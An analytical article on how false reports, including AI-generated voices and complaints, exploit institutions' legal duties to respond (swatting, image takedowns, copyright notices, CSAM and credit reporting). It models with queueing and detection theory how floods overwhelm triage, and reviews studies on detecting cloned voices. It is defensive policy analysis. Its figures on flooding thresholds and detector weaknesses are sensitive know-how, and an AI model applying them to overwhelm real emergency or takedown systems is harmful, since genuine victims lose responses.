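# Synthetic Content Used to Trigger Mandatory Institutional Responses

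## Duties to respond and the false reports that exploit them

A mandatory response is an action that a law, a binding rule or a fixed policy requires an institution to take once it receives a qualifying report. For example, police drive to an address because a caller says someone is shooting there, a website removes an image within two days of a complaint, and a credit bureau hides a debt from lenders after a consumer says it isn't theirs. The report, image, call or notice that sets off the action is its trigger. In each case, the institution must act before it can be sure the trigger is true.

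People can abuse that gap. A false report is one the sender knows is untrue, unlike the mistaken or useless reports that every hotline also receives. The best-known abuse is swatting, a hoax report of a violent emergency meant to send armed police to a place. Hoaxers did this with ordinary telephones long before generative AI. They can now use synthetic content, meaning text, voices, images or video from a generative AI system, to fake a frightened caller, a photograph or a formal complaint.

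### Why institutions bind themselves

Ignoring a true report usually does far more harm than responding to a false one. Let p be the chance that a report is true, L the loss from ignoring a true report, and C the loss from responding. The average loss is pL if the report is ignored and C if it is answered. If a response averts all of L, responding is better whenever p is greater than C/L. So if ignoring a real shooting is a thousand times worse than a wasted trip, police should go even when they think the chance of a real shooting is just above one in a thousand.

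That explains why institutions respond, but it doesn't quite explain why they have a rule, since a sensible official could weigh each report separately. Rules exist partly because call-takers, who answer and classify emergency calls, have very little time to weigh each one. They also exist because some institutions would rather not act at all. A platform, for example, gains little by removing a stranger's private photograph. US lawmakers have mostly worried about missed reports. The *REPORT Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for an online provider's first failure to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from $150,000 to as much as $850,000 and widened the duty to cover child sex trafficking and enticement, but it set no fine for reporting too much.

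The calculation assumes that C is small and falls on the institution, but in a swatting, most of it may fall on the person who opens the door to armed police. It also assumes that p is fixed. Once people know that any plausible report gets a response, some of them will send false ones, and p will fall. With a threshold of one in a thousand, p can fall a long way before the institution has any reason, by this calculation, to stop responding.

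### The main duties

Emergency dispatch is the most familiar duty to respond and the least codified. In the United States, local agencies write the protocols that determine which units go to which calls. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1038, reproduced by FindLaw, makes it a crime to convey believable false information about listed offences, including explosives, firearms and terrorism crimes. A convicted sender must also repay state and local governments and nonprofit fire and rescue services for the cost of their response.

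Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence must report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. The center must then make the report available to law enforcement. Providers have no duty to scan for CSAM, so a provider may learn of it from a user's complaint. Providers also decide what information to include, so a report with little detail satisfies the law.

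The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, real or AI-made, at the request of the person shown in it. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties took effect in May 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, started enforcing them. The FTC has also opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply, as it announced in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

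Copyright takedown is an older system. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide to the relevant part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that hosts users' uploads avoids damages for their infringements if it removes material after receiving a proper notice, a protection called the "safe harbour". The site then tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice, and it restores the material unless the original sender goes to court. A site that loses the safe harbour risks statutory damages under the Copyright Act.

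The last duty falls on credit bureaus. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), section 605B of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau must stop reporting any entry that a consumer identifies as the result of identity theft. The consumer must prove their identity and attach an identity theft report, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines as a copy of an official report, filed with a law enforcement agency, that exposes the filer to criminal penalties if it is false.

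The duties differ most in what a liar risks.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for inaction | Penalty for a false report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | Call about an immediate threat to life | At once, under local protocol | Varies by place | Up to 5 years in prison, 20 if serious injury results, life if someone dies; repayment of response costs | FindLaw |
| Provider report of CSAM | Provider's actual knowledge of an apparent offence | As soon as reasonably possible | For knowing and wilful failure, up to $850,000, then $1 million; for providers under 100 million monthly users, $600,000, then $850,000 | None in the section | U.S. Code |
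| Copyright takedown | Notice from the owner or an agent | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of days | Loss of safe harbour; ordinary statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work | Damages, costs and legal fees for knowing misrepresentation; perjury for falsely claiming to act for the owner | U.S. Copyright Office, Stanford |
| Copyright put-back | Counter-notice from the uploader | 10 to 14 business days | Loss of protection against the uploader's claims | Damages, costs and legal fees; perjury | U.S. Copyright Office |
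| Removal of intimate images | Request from the person depicted or an agent | 48 hours | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | None in the Act | U.S. Congress, FTC |
| Identity theft block | Proof of identity, official report, list of entries, statement disowning them | 4 business days | Civil liability under the Act's general provisions | Criminal penalties for the false official report; refusal or reversal of the block | U.S. Code, CFPB |

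General laws on fraud or false statements may still apply to some people who lie in a CSAM complaint or an image-removal request. But the lack of a specific penalty matters for intimate images, because anyone can fill in the form and claim to be the person depicted or to act for them. The Act gives the uploader no counter-notice and no right to have the image restored. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, provided the facts made its publication appear unlawful, but gives no similar protection to a platform that delays removal because it has doubts. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, advises that a single complaint showing a valid request and a live image is enough to establish a violation. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove an image even when they doubt the request.

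There is a fair case for writing the law this way, because intimate images spread fast, and a victim who must swear an affidavit or wait out a dispute may lose most of the benefit of removal. Copyright law gives the accused more protection, though it also favours the accuser. The sender of a notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the owner. An uploader who objects must swear that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even after a successful objection, the material usually stays offline for at least ten business days, and repeated notices can lead to the loss of the uploader's account.

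Section 605B imposes the most friction on senders, meaning any cost or step that an institution places on them, such as a fee, an identity check or a limit on the number of submissions. It requires both an identity check and an official report. A bureau may also refuse or reverse a block if it reasonably determines that the request rested on a material misrepresentation. Even so, according to the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, when the FTC first defined the identity theft report it foresaw abuse by credit-repair firms, which charge people to clean up their credit files.

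Only the CSAM report, the image removal and the identity theft block are duties in the strict legal sense. The U.S. Copyright Office says that answering a takedown notice is always voluntary, but a site with millions of uploads can hardly do without the safe harbour that depends on answering, so the condition works like a duty. Dispatch protocols also work like duties, as would a platform's policy of hiding a post after a set number of complaints or a bank's policy of freezing an account after a particular alert. The legal basis matters little to the person affected, but it should matter to the institution, which can quickly change its own policy but cannot extend a 48-hour deadline set by statute.

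### What the senders want

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) sorts the abuse of reporting systems into six classes and tests part of the scheme on call logs from VOICE, a US government hotline about crimes by immigrants. The hotline was the target of a large spam campaign.

Deceptive reports are meant to fool an operator or a spam filter. Abnormal reports contain things the system's designers never planned for, such as opinions, trolling, threats, abuse and accidental calls. Overloading uses spam, coordinated raids or jammed lines to keep the system from taking reports. Information leakage, coercion and surveillance are harms that people can inflict on each other, or the state can inflict on them, through a reporting system.

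People often exploit duties to respond without lying. A true tip about someone's immigration status leaks private information, and a threat to call the police can work without any call. Laufer and Grupen count exaggerated reports as deceptive, but these come from people with real problems who want faster service. Senders of the other false reports have two aims, a distinction Laufer and Grupen also draw within their deceptive class. Some make weaponised reports to harm a third person through the institution's response, and swatting is the clearest example. Others use report flooding to exhaust the institution, sending so many reports, or reports that take so much work, that it cannot handle them properly.

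Some false reports don't fit neatly into either flooding or weaponised reports. Laufer and Grupen describe "poison reports", believable falsehoods that damage a platform's ability to tell true reports from false ones. These harm the record more than they use up staff time, but their main effect on the institution is extra checking, so they are closer to flooding than to weaponised reports. Exhausting an institution's staff can also be a form of protest. Laufer and Grupen allow for "legitimate misuse" by people who think a reporting system should not exist, and a protester's fake calls take up as much of an operator's time as a vandal's.

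Swatters used to target private individuals they disliked. In an update to an April 2025 alert, the FBI now reports a shift towards schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings, with coordinated calls that target many locations at once. Each call frightens the people inside a building and makes the responding units unavailable for real emergencies, so one campaign can serve both aims.

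### Base rate, precision and cost ratio

Institutions defend themselves mainly by triage, which means sorting reports by urgency or credibility before full investigation. How well triage works depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that are true. Precision is the share of true reports among those that a filter passes on. If b is the base rate, s the share of true reports that the filter passes and f the share of false reports that it wrongly passes, then

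precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

A hypothetical hotline receives 500 true and 500 false reports a week, and its filter passes 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Investigators get 475 true reports and 50 false ones, so about 90% of the reports they receive are true. If someone sends 9,500 more false reports in one week, the same filter passes 475 true reports and 1,000 false ones. The share that are true drops to 32%, and investigators have nearly three times as many reports to review.

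The cost ratio is what a false report costs the responder divided by what it costs the sender. If a complaint takes $40 of staff time to handle and $4 of effort to write, the ratio is 10. If a language model cuts the writing cost to four cents, the ratio rises to 1,000, even though the institution still spends $40. Friction lowers the ratio by raising the sender's cost.

### What generation changes

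Institutions could often cope with false reports because convincing ones took work, which kept them few, and those produced in bulk tended to be crude and look alike. Generative AI weakens this trade-off between quantity and quality by making false reports easier to produce, more varied and more automated, with more realistic evidence.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, give the fullest account of how reducing the effort of making a request affects demand. People dealing with a government office have to learn the rules, comply with them and put up with the process, and AI agents can reduce all of that effort. If people submit a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, reducing the effort should bring more requests. This happened without AI in Boston, where reports rose by 33% when the city introduced an app for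 requesting services. Such a surge can happen without malice, and Schmitz and colleagues raise deliberate flooding by hostile actors only as a possibility. They also distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their complexity, such as a complaint growing from one page to thirty, which a cap on numbers would do little to address.

The price of producing a false report probably matters most where a written claim is enough to trigger a response, as with a takedown notice or an image-removal request. It matters less where the sender must first get an official report on file and prove their identity.

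Realism affects whether triage can distinguish false reports from true ones. The spam in the VOICE logs was often obvious, such as calls about UFOs. Laufer and Grupen warned that reports resembling true ones would do more damage and that language models might produce them in large numbers, though this was conjecture in 2022. Voice calls have a similar weakness. Some of the FBI's warning signs for swatting concern the caller's delivery, such as an oddly calm manner or the sound of someone reading a script, and a synthetic voice need not show these signs. Other signs concern the situation. A real shooting in a public place generally brings calls from several witnesses, so a single report is suspicious however realistic the voice is.

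Varied wording defeats duplicate checks. The VOICE spammers covered many topics but used similar wording within each, so a reviewer could dismiss a whole cluster after a quick look. Using a model, spammers can word every report differently with almost no extra effort, which means someone has to read each one.

Automation, the fourth change, has the thinnest evidence. Software agents can already fill in web forms, track deadlines, answer follow-up questions and respond to refusals, so one person could in principle pursue hundreds of cases at once. But in the 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected from 11 jurisdictions, almost all the AI use they could identify was people generating text and doing the rest by hand. They found no evidence yet of agents working through government websites on their own. Their volume figures end in 2025, and they included a surge only if an official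 or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for it, so the collection would miss agents that nobody noticed.

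## Theory: why a small flood can cause a large delay

A small flood of false reports can cause long delays. If an institution is already busy, a 20% rise in reports can overwhelm it, and the last few reports before it is overwhelmed cause most of the delay.

### The simplest queue

Delay depends mainly on utilisation, which is the work arriving divided by the capacity to do it. If utilisation stays above 1, the backlog keeps growing. Delays get long well before utilisation reaches 1, because reports arrive in clusters and staff can't use the lulls between them to work ahead. The less spare capacity staff have, the longer they take to clear each cluster, and the more likely the next one is to arrive before they finish.

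The simplest model has one server. Reports arrive at random around a steady average rate, and handling times also vary at random around an average. On average, the server can handle K reports an hour, and A reports arrive each hour. The average time W from a report's arrival to its completion follows in three steps.

1. A new report finds, on average, N reports already there. Each takes 1/K hours to handle, and so does the new one, so W = (N + 1)/K. (The half-finished report counts as a whole one because, under the model's assumption about handling times, the work already done on a report gives no clue to how much remains.)
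2. N depends on W in turn. If 200 reports arrive every hour and each stays for a tenth of an hour, about 20 are there at any moment. In general N = A × W, a rule known as Little's law.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = (AW + 1)/K, which rearranges to W = 1/(K − A).

The average time a report takes, including the wait, is one divided by the spare capacity. Suppose a centre can handle 240 reports an hour and receives 200 true ones. Its spare capacity is 40 an hour, so the average report takes a minute and a half. False reports use up some of that spare capacity, which makes the average time longer.

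| False reports per hour | All reports per hour | Utilisation | Average time per report | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 83% | 1.5 minutes | 5 |
| 30 | 230 | 96% | 6 minutes | 23 |
| 39 | 239 | 99.6% | 1 hour | 239 |
| 50 | 250 | 104% | Keeps rising | Backlog grows by 10 every hour |

The first 30 false reports quadruple the average time, and the next nine multiply that by ten. If the same centre received only 100 true reports an hour, all 39 false ones would raise the average time from about 26 seconds to 36, and probably nobody would notice.

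The one-hour figure is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes weeks to reach it. If someone sent 39 false reports an hour for a single eight-hour night, the delay by morning would be about 12 minutes. To cause delays of an hour or more in one night, the sender would have to push the centre well past capacity. At 100 false reports an hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 480 reports, or two hours of work, after eight hours. When the flood stops, the centre can clear the backlog only with its usual spare capacity of 40 reports an hour, which takes another 12 hours.

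According to Schmitz and colleagues, government services often run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal obligations to keep overheads low, and some governments leave procedures burdensome to hold down demand. Good planning can also reduce spare capacity. *Forecasting emergency medical service call arrival rates* (2011) uses forecasts of each hour's calls to determine how many ambulances should be on duty. Better forecasts let a service keep fewer idle crews, so it has less reserve for unexpected calls.

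### What the simple queue leaves out

The model treats a whole centre as one worker who deals with each report in 15 seconds. A real centre with the same capacity might have 20 call-takers who each spend five minutes on a call. Every call then takes at least five minutes, even on a quiet night, but the wait for an answer follows almost the same pattern as in the model. It is about 30 seconds with no false reports, nearly five minutes with 30 an hour, and 59 minutes with 39 an hour.

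The model also assumes that the queue can grow without limit. In *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024), a call to an emergency centre reaches a free call-taker, waits on hold, or gets a busy signal if every phone line is in use. Once the lines are full, a centre that can handle 240 calls an hour and receives 250 will lose about ten an hour. About eight of those ten will be from people with real emergencies, since four-fifths of the callers in the example are genuine.

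People who can't get through usually try again. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) modelled Missouri's call centre for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, which was overloaded by ordinary applicants without any attacker. Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres, assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good, so an overloaded queue partly corrects itself. But SNAP applicants need an interview to get their benefits, so they call back. In Missouri, callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some people rang ten or twenty times. Daw and colleagues found that Erlang-A recommends too few staff in this situation because congestion generates new calls. They fitted their model to figures disclosed in a lawsuit, so its outputs are rough, but the mechanism should apply at least as strongly to people in an emergency.

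Counting reports can also be misleading, because utilisation depends on how long reports take to handle as well as how many arrive. If long machine-written complaints raise the average handling time by 20%, the example centre's capacity drops from 240 reports an hour to 200, and its usual volume is enough to fill it.

The difference between the number of reports and the work they create is largest in policing. *Cyber-Physical Queueing-Network Model for Risk Management in Next-Generation Emergency Response Systems* (2021) treats a 911 centre as two linked queues, one for processing calls and one for dispatching vehicles, and dispatch has traditionally been the bigger concern in congested cities. A hoax call might occupy a call-taker for five minutes and several police cars for an hour. If a district has ten cars and genuine incidents keep seven busy, a single hoax that requires four cars leaves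 it one car short. Swatting can therefore overload the dispatch queue with far fewer calls than it would take to jam the phones.

### Priorities and extra staff

Most emergency services deal with the most serious reports first, and a filter can help to identify them. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2023) analysed how such a filter's mistakes affect waiting times in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In their example, software flags scans that may show a stroke or a similar emergency, and the radiologist reads flagged scans first, interrupting work on other scans if necessary. The wait for a flagged scan then depends only on how many scans the software flags, rightly or wrongly. The researchers found that such software helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics.

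The same reasoning applies to the report centre. Suppose a filter flags 98% of true reports and 5% of false ones, and 50 false reports an hour arrive alongside the 200 true ones. Staff get about 199 flagged reports an hour, so a flagged report still takes about a minute and a half. The backlog grows only among the unflagged reports, which arrive at about 52 an hour, about four of them true. After eight hours, a new unflagged report waits almost two hours, compared with about 20 minutes if the centre had no priorities. The filter therefore shortens the wait for 98% of true reports but lengthens it for the other 2%.

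Prioritising flagged reports also makes the centre much harder to flood. Without priorities, 40 false reports an hour use up the spare capacity. With them, overloading the flagged queue takes 880 an hour, because only one in 20 false reports gets flagged. If synthetic content were good enough to get half of the false reports flagged, 88 an hour would be enough.

Another way to set priorities is by job length. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) analyses a queue with two classes, in which jobs expected to be short go first. As utilisation approaches 1, this queue grows more slowly than an unsorted one, even when some jobs are sorted wrongly, provided the errors stay within certain limits.

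Extra staff can shorten delays as sharply as a flood lengthens them. If the centre facing 250 reports an hour raises its capacity from 240 to 270, the backlog stops growing and the average time settles at three minutes. But staff are hard to add in time. Missouri had 200 to 300 people divided among several tasks and estimated that it needed more than 400 on calls alone to answer 80% of them within two minutes. SNAP rules also require public employees hired on merit for eligibility work, and the policy is complicated, so turnover is high and training is slow. Daw and colleagues calculate that an agency can reach the same waiting times with fewer hires if it also shortens calls or makes people renew their benefits less often. These changes take months to set up, so they suit lasting growth in demand better than a sudden one-night flood, when the centre has only the people it can call in.

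### How a flood spoils a filter

The filter in that example is excellent for small floods, but its precision falls sharply in a large one, as the hypothetical hotline's did. Suppose there are 100 true reports and a growing number of false ones, and the filter again passes 98% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones.

| False reports received | True reports passed | False reports passed | Precision |
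|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 98 | 45 | 69% |
| 9,900 | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 99,900 | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

In every row, the filter is about 20 times as likely to pass a true report as a false one, so passing the filter multiplies the odds that a report is true by about 20. This raises odds of 1 to 9 to roughly 2 to 1, but raises odds of 1 to 999 to only 1 to 51. To keep precision at 69% in the last row while still passing 98 true reports, the filter would have to pass only about one false report in 2,200, instead of one in 20.

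Staff who find that nearly everything they check is false tend to demand more evidence before they act. Signal detection theory describes the consequences. True reports tend to come with more evidence than false ones, but the two ranges overlap, so staff pick a threshold and act on every report above it. Their performance depends on where they set the threshold and on how far apart the two ranges are, which in turn depends on their skill and on the evidence itself. Raising the threshold lets fewer false reports through, but it always lets fewer true ones through as well.

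A flood of false reports can cause a filter to reject many true ones. Suppose that the evidence in true and false reports follows two bell curves of equal width, and that the filter passes 98% of true reports and 5% of false ones. The centres of the curves are then 3.7 standard deviations apart. With 100 true reports and 900 false ones, 69% of the reports that pass are true. To keep that share when false reports rise to 9,900, operators have to raise the threshold until only 85 true reports pass. At 99,900 false reports, only 60 pass, so 38 people lose the response they would have received before the flood, although the senders of the false reports did nothing to those people's reports.

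Realistic fakes do a different kind of damage by bringing the curves for true and false reports closer together. If the distance between them shrinks from 3.7 standard deviations to 2, a threshold that still passes 98% of true reports also passes 52% of false ones. Generative AI could do both kinds of damage at once.

As a queue fills, it eventually makes sense for operators to raise the threshold, even when the stakes are very high, because each extra report makes everyone else wait longer. The earlier calculation left out this delay and counted only the burden of the trip itself. It put the bar for a reported shooting at about one chance in a thousand, which means police should answer every report that passes even in the worst row of the table, where about one in 50 is true. In the example centre, when 200 reports arrive an hour, one more adds about nine minutes of waiting in total, counting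 its own. It adds 2.4 hours when 230 arrive and 240 hours when 239 arrive.

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly and less reliably, as hospital staff do around bedside monitors that sound all day. Some of this alarm fatigue is a sensible increase in the threshold for responding. But tired people who expect the next report to be false may also examine it less carefully, which makes them worse at telling true reports from false ones. A higher threshold misses some true reports but screens out false ones, whereas careless checking misses true reports without that benefit. Managers can reset a threshold when the flood ends, but staff may take longer to trust reports again.

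### Crying wolf without a liar

A reporting duty can produce a flood of reports by itself, even if no one lies. Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. In Előd Takáts's economic model of this duty, published in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), higher fines for not reporting can leave investigators knowing less.

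The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer that may or may not be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a signal that is usually right but never certain. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It then chooses how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

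Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one transfer in ten is laundering (unrealistically high, but it simplifies the arithmetic), the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring costs $200 and filing costs $100. If the bank reports only the transfers that look bad, it files on 18% of all transfers, and half of those are laundering. About 1.2% of the unreported transfers are laundering too. In the model, the government investigates in proportion to its suspicion, so assume it has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 1.2% chance for an unreported one. It then catches 45% of all laundering.

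When a transfer looks fine, a bank that doesn't report it is fined only if the transfer turns out to be laundering and the government finds out, which happens about once in 6,700 times. If the fine is below about $672,000, the average cost of not reporting is less than the $100 cost of filing, so the bank reports only transfers that look bad. If the fine is higher, reporting every transfer is cheaper, but the reports then no longer help the government distinguish suspicious transfers from the rest. The government goes back to treating every transfer as having a one-in-ten chance of being laundering, and it catches only 10% of laundering, the same as if the bank reported nothing.

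A fine can also be too low. Below about $199,000 in this example, the bank does better to skip monitoring and risk the fine. The number of prosecutions therefore rises with fines at first and later falls back to where it began, a pattern that Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". The model also implies that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder, and each missed report is more likely to cost the bank money.

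The cost of filing matters as much as the fine. If software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the highest fine that still keeps the bank selective drops to about $67,000, while the lowest fine that makes it monitor is still about $184,000. No fine then makes the bank both monitor carefully and report selectively. Takáts expected new technology to cause this problem and proposed charging banks a fee for each report. Each report makes all the others a little less informative, and a bank ignores that effect unless it has to pay for it. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed incentives without adding much to banks' costs.

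Takáts checked the model against US data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed flat. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report to protect themselves whether or not they are suspicious. These trends fit the model, but they come from one country over less than a decade, and much else changed after September 2001, including what federal investigators spent their time on. The prosecution figures also leave out cases in which a bank's report helped convict someone of fraud or tax evasion.

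*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records to compare Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, but the increase wasn't limited to poor-quality reports. This result can fit Takáts's model, in which a moderate amount of pressure also improves reporting, but it means that a rising number of reports is not by itself a sign of crying wolf.

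The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the United States has continued to climb from below 700,000 in 2004. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The bureau issued more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases in fiscal 2025. Part of the growth since the 1990s came from extending the reporting duty to businesses such as casinos and money transmitters. A few large institutions account for much of the volume, with the top ten filers making about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

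It's hard to say how many of these reports are useful. Two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want fewer filings, told FinCEN that about 4% lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. That figure comes from a 2018 study by a banking trade group, which also has an interest in fewer filings. As evidence that the filings are used, FinCEN says that 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service in fiscal 2025 began with a filing under the bank-reporting laws, usually a suspicious activity report. Government users also searched the filings more than 63.9 million times that year. Searching probably weakens the crying-wolf effect, because an investigator who already has a suspect's name can look it up and ignore the millions of other reports. Staff who use reports to decide whom to investigate have to sort through them all.

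The worry has still shaped policy. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes how the United States and Europe both moved from fixed rules towards risk-based reporting to cut useless reports. In October 2025, as FinCEN (2025) clarified when banks need not file, a Treasury official warned against "overwhelming the system with noise". In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed an overhaul of its rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If regulators carry this out, the expected penalty for a single missed report should fall, which is roughly what Takáts recommended.

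The banks in Takáts's model are honest, but his argument is also relevant to deliberate floods. A bank that reports only what it finds suspicious will filter out some fabricated complaints. Once fines push it to report everything, those complaints reach the government too. Online platforms face similar incentives over CSAM, with heavy fines for failing to report and none for reporting too much, and the tiplines that receive their reports have backlogs.

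### When the institution may not refuse work

An overloaded business can shed load by closing its phone line, raising its prices or dropping its least valuable customers, but an institution with a legal duty to respond generally can't. At Missouri's SNAP call centre, some of the load disappeared anyway. Applicants who never got through missed their interviews, and the state then denied them benefits for missing the interview. In one month of 2023, the state denied half of all applicants this way. In the resulting lawsuit, Holmes v. Knodell, a federal judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first such ruling about how a call centre operates. The judge told the state to improve access, but no uniform federal standard sets how quickly a SNAP call centre must answer.

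When an institution has a legal deadline to respond, overload can put it in breach of the law within days. Suppose a platform must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request, can examine 240 requests an hour and receives 200 true ones an hour. If someone adds 240 false requests an hour, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, and after about two and a half days new requests start to miss the deadline. The platform can't refuse the requests and probably can't train more reviewers that fast, but it can stop checking whether requests are true. If verification takes up two-thirds of the time spent on each request, dropping it raises capacity from 240 to 720 an hour and nearly eliminates the delay. Every false request then succeeds, and the flood harms the people whose images the platform wrongly removes.

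This is the reverse of what signal detection theory predicts for tired operators, who become harder to convince. The difference comes from how much work it takes to act. Removing an image takes a platform almost no effort, so under pressure it acts on everything. Investigating a tip takes hours, so an overloaded investigator acts on fewer of them. Sending armed police also takes a lot of resources, but a dispatcher can't safely ignore a reported shooting. A dispatcher who skips the checks sends out more cars, which adds to the load. Unless friction reduces the number of false calls or someone supplies more cars, people with less urgent calls wait longer.

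## Experiments: whether synthetic reports deceive people, filters and institutions

The damage from a flood of false reports depends on how often people and software mistake fake material for real. Researchers have measured this for cloned voices, generated letters and altered images. One group also tested how a platform handles false complaints with and without a law behind them.

### Cloned voices

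Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States from only two short recordings of each person. They then played clips to 604 online listeners in two groups.

The first group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker's voice, the median listener judged that the same person was speaking 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

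The second group heard one clip at a time, knew that some were cloned, and had to label each one real or fake. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices; guessing would score 50%. The signal detection curves for real and cloned voices are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.7 for the hypothetical filter in the queue examples. If one call in 100 used a clone, about 98 of every 100 callers that such listeners labelled fake would be real people.

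Listeners did somewhat better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The average clip lasted only about five seconds, so listeners might detect a synthetic voice more often in a real conversation. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. Their follow-up with 30 listeners also suggested that longer, unscripted speech helps, but it couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

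Newer voice clones have not changed detection accuracy much. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cloned four American and British newsreaders with open-source software and cleaned up the results by hand. Their 30 laboratory listeners recognised 63% of the clones and 70% of the real recordings. Of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed, five found accuracies between 60% and 80%, and most of the others found lower figures. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites, estimated average accuracy for audio at 62%, but from only eight results.

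Listeners scored much lower in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which used the opening lines of scam calls. Two men and two synthetic voices read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, and 22 listeners judged all 16 clips. They were right 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so this doesn't show that they did worse than chance. The listeners showed almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart. For six of the eight synthetic clips the most common answer was "human", and for five of the eight human clips it was "AI". Many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for both. The study is too small to show how common such confusion is.

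All of these studies test whether synthetic voices can be detected, but a call-taker has to decide whether a report is true. Even perfect detection would not be enough for that, because a hoaxer can lie in their own voice and someone who can't speak may report a real fire through a speech app.

### Detectors on the telephone

Software detects synthetic voices better than people do on clean recordings, but according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), it often relies on traces at frequencies above 8 kHz, which phone compression discards.

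Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a fake-speech detector on 36 acoustic features and tested it on speech under seven compression conditions. Compression raised its equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real voices, from 9.5% to 23.5%. The rate for a version using only the four features most robust to compression rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but that was barely better than the full version on compressed speech.

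*SENTRY* (2026) describes another detector that performed much better. Its equal error rate was 5.05% through a narrowband telephone channel, against 1.25% on a different, higher-quality set of recordings. The table puts people and software on one scale by assuming that the evidence for real and synthetic voices follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Judge | Synthetic voices recognised | Real voices recognised | Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Source |
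|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 online listeners, clear audio | 61% | 67% | 0.7 | Barrington and colleagues |
| 30 laboratory listeners, clear audio | 63% | 70% | 0.9 | Gohsen and colleagues |
| 36-feature detector, no compression mismatch | 90.5% | 90.5% | 2.6 | Sukhdeve and colleagues |
| Same detector, compressed audio | 76.5% | 76.5% | 1.4 | Sukhdeve and colleagues |
| SENTRY, narrowband telephone channel | 95% | 95% | 3.3 | *SENTRY* |

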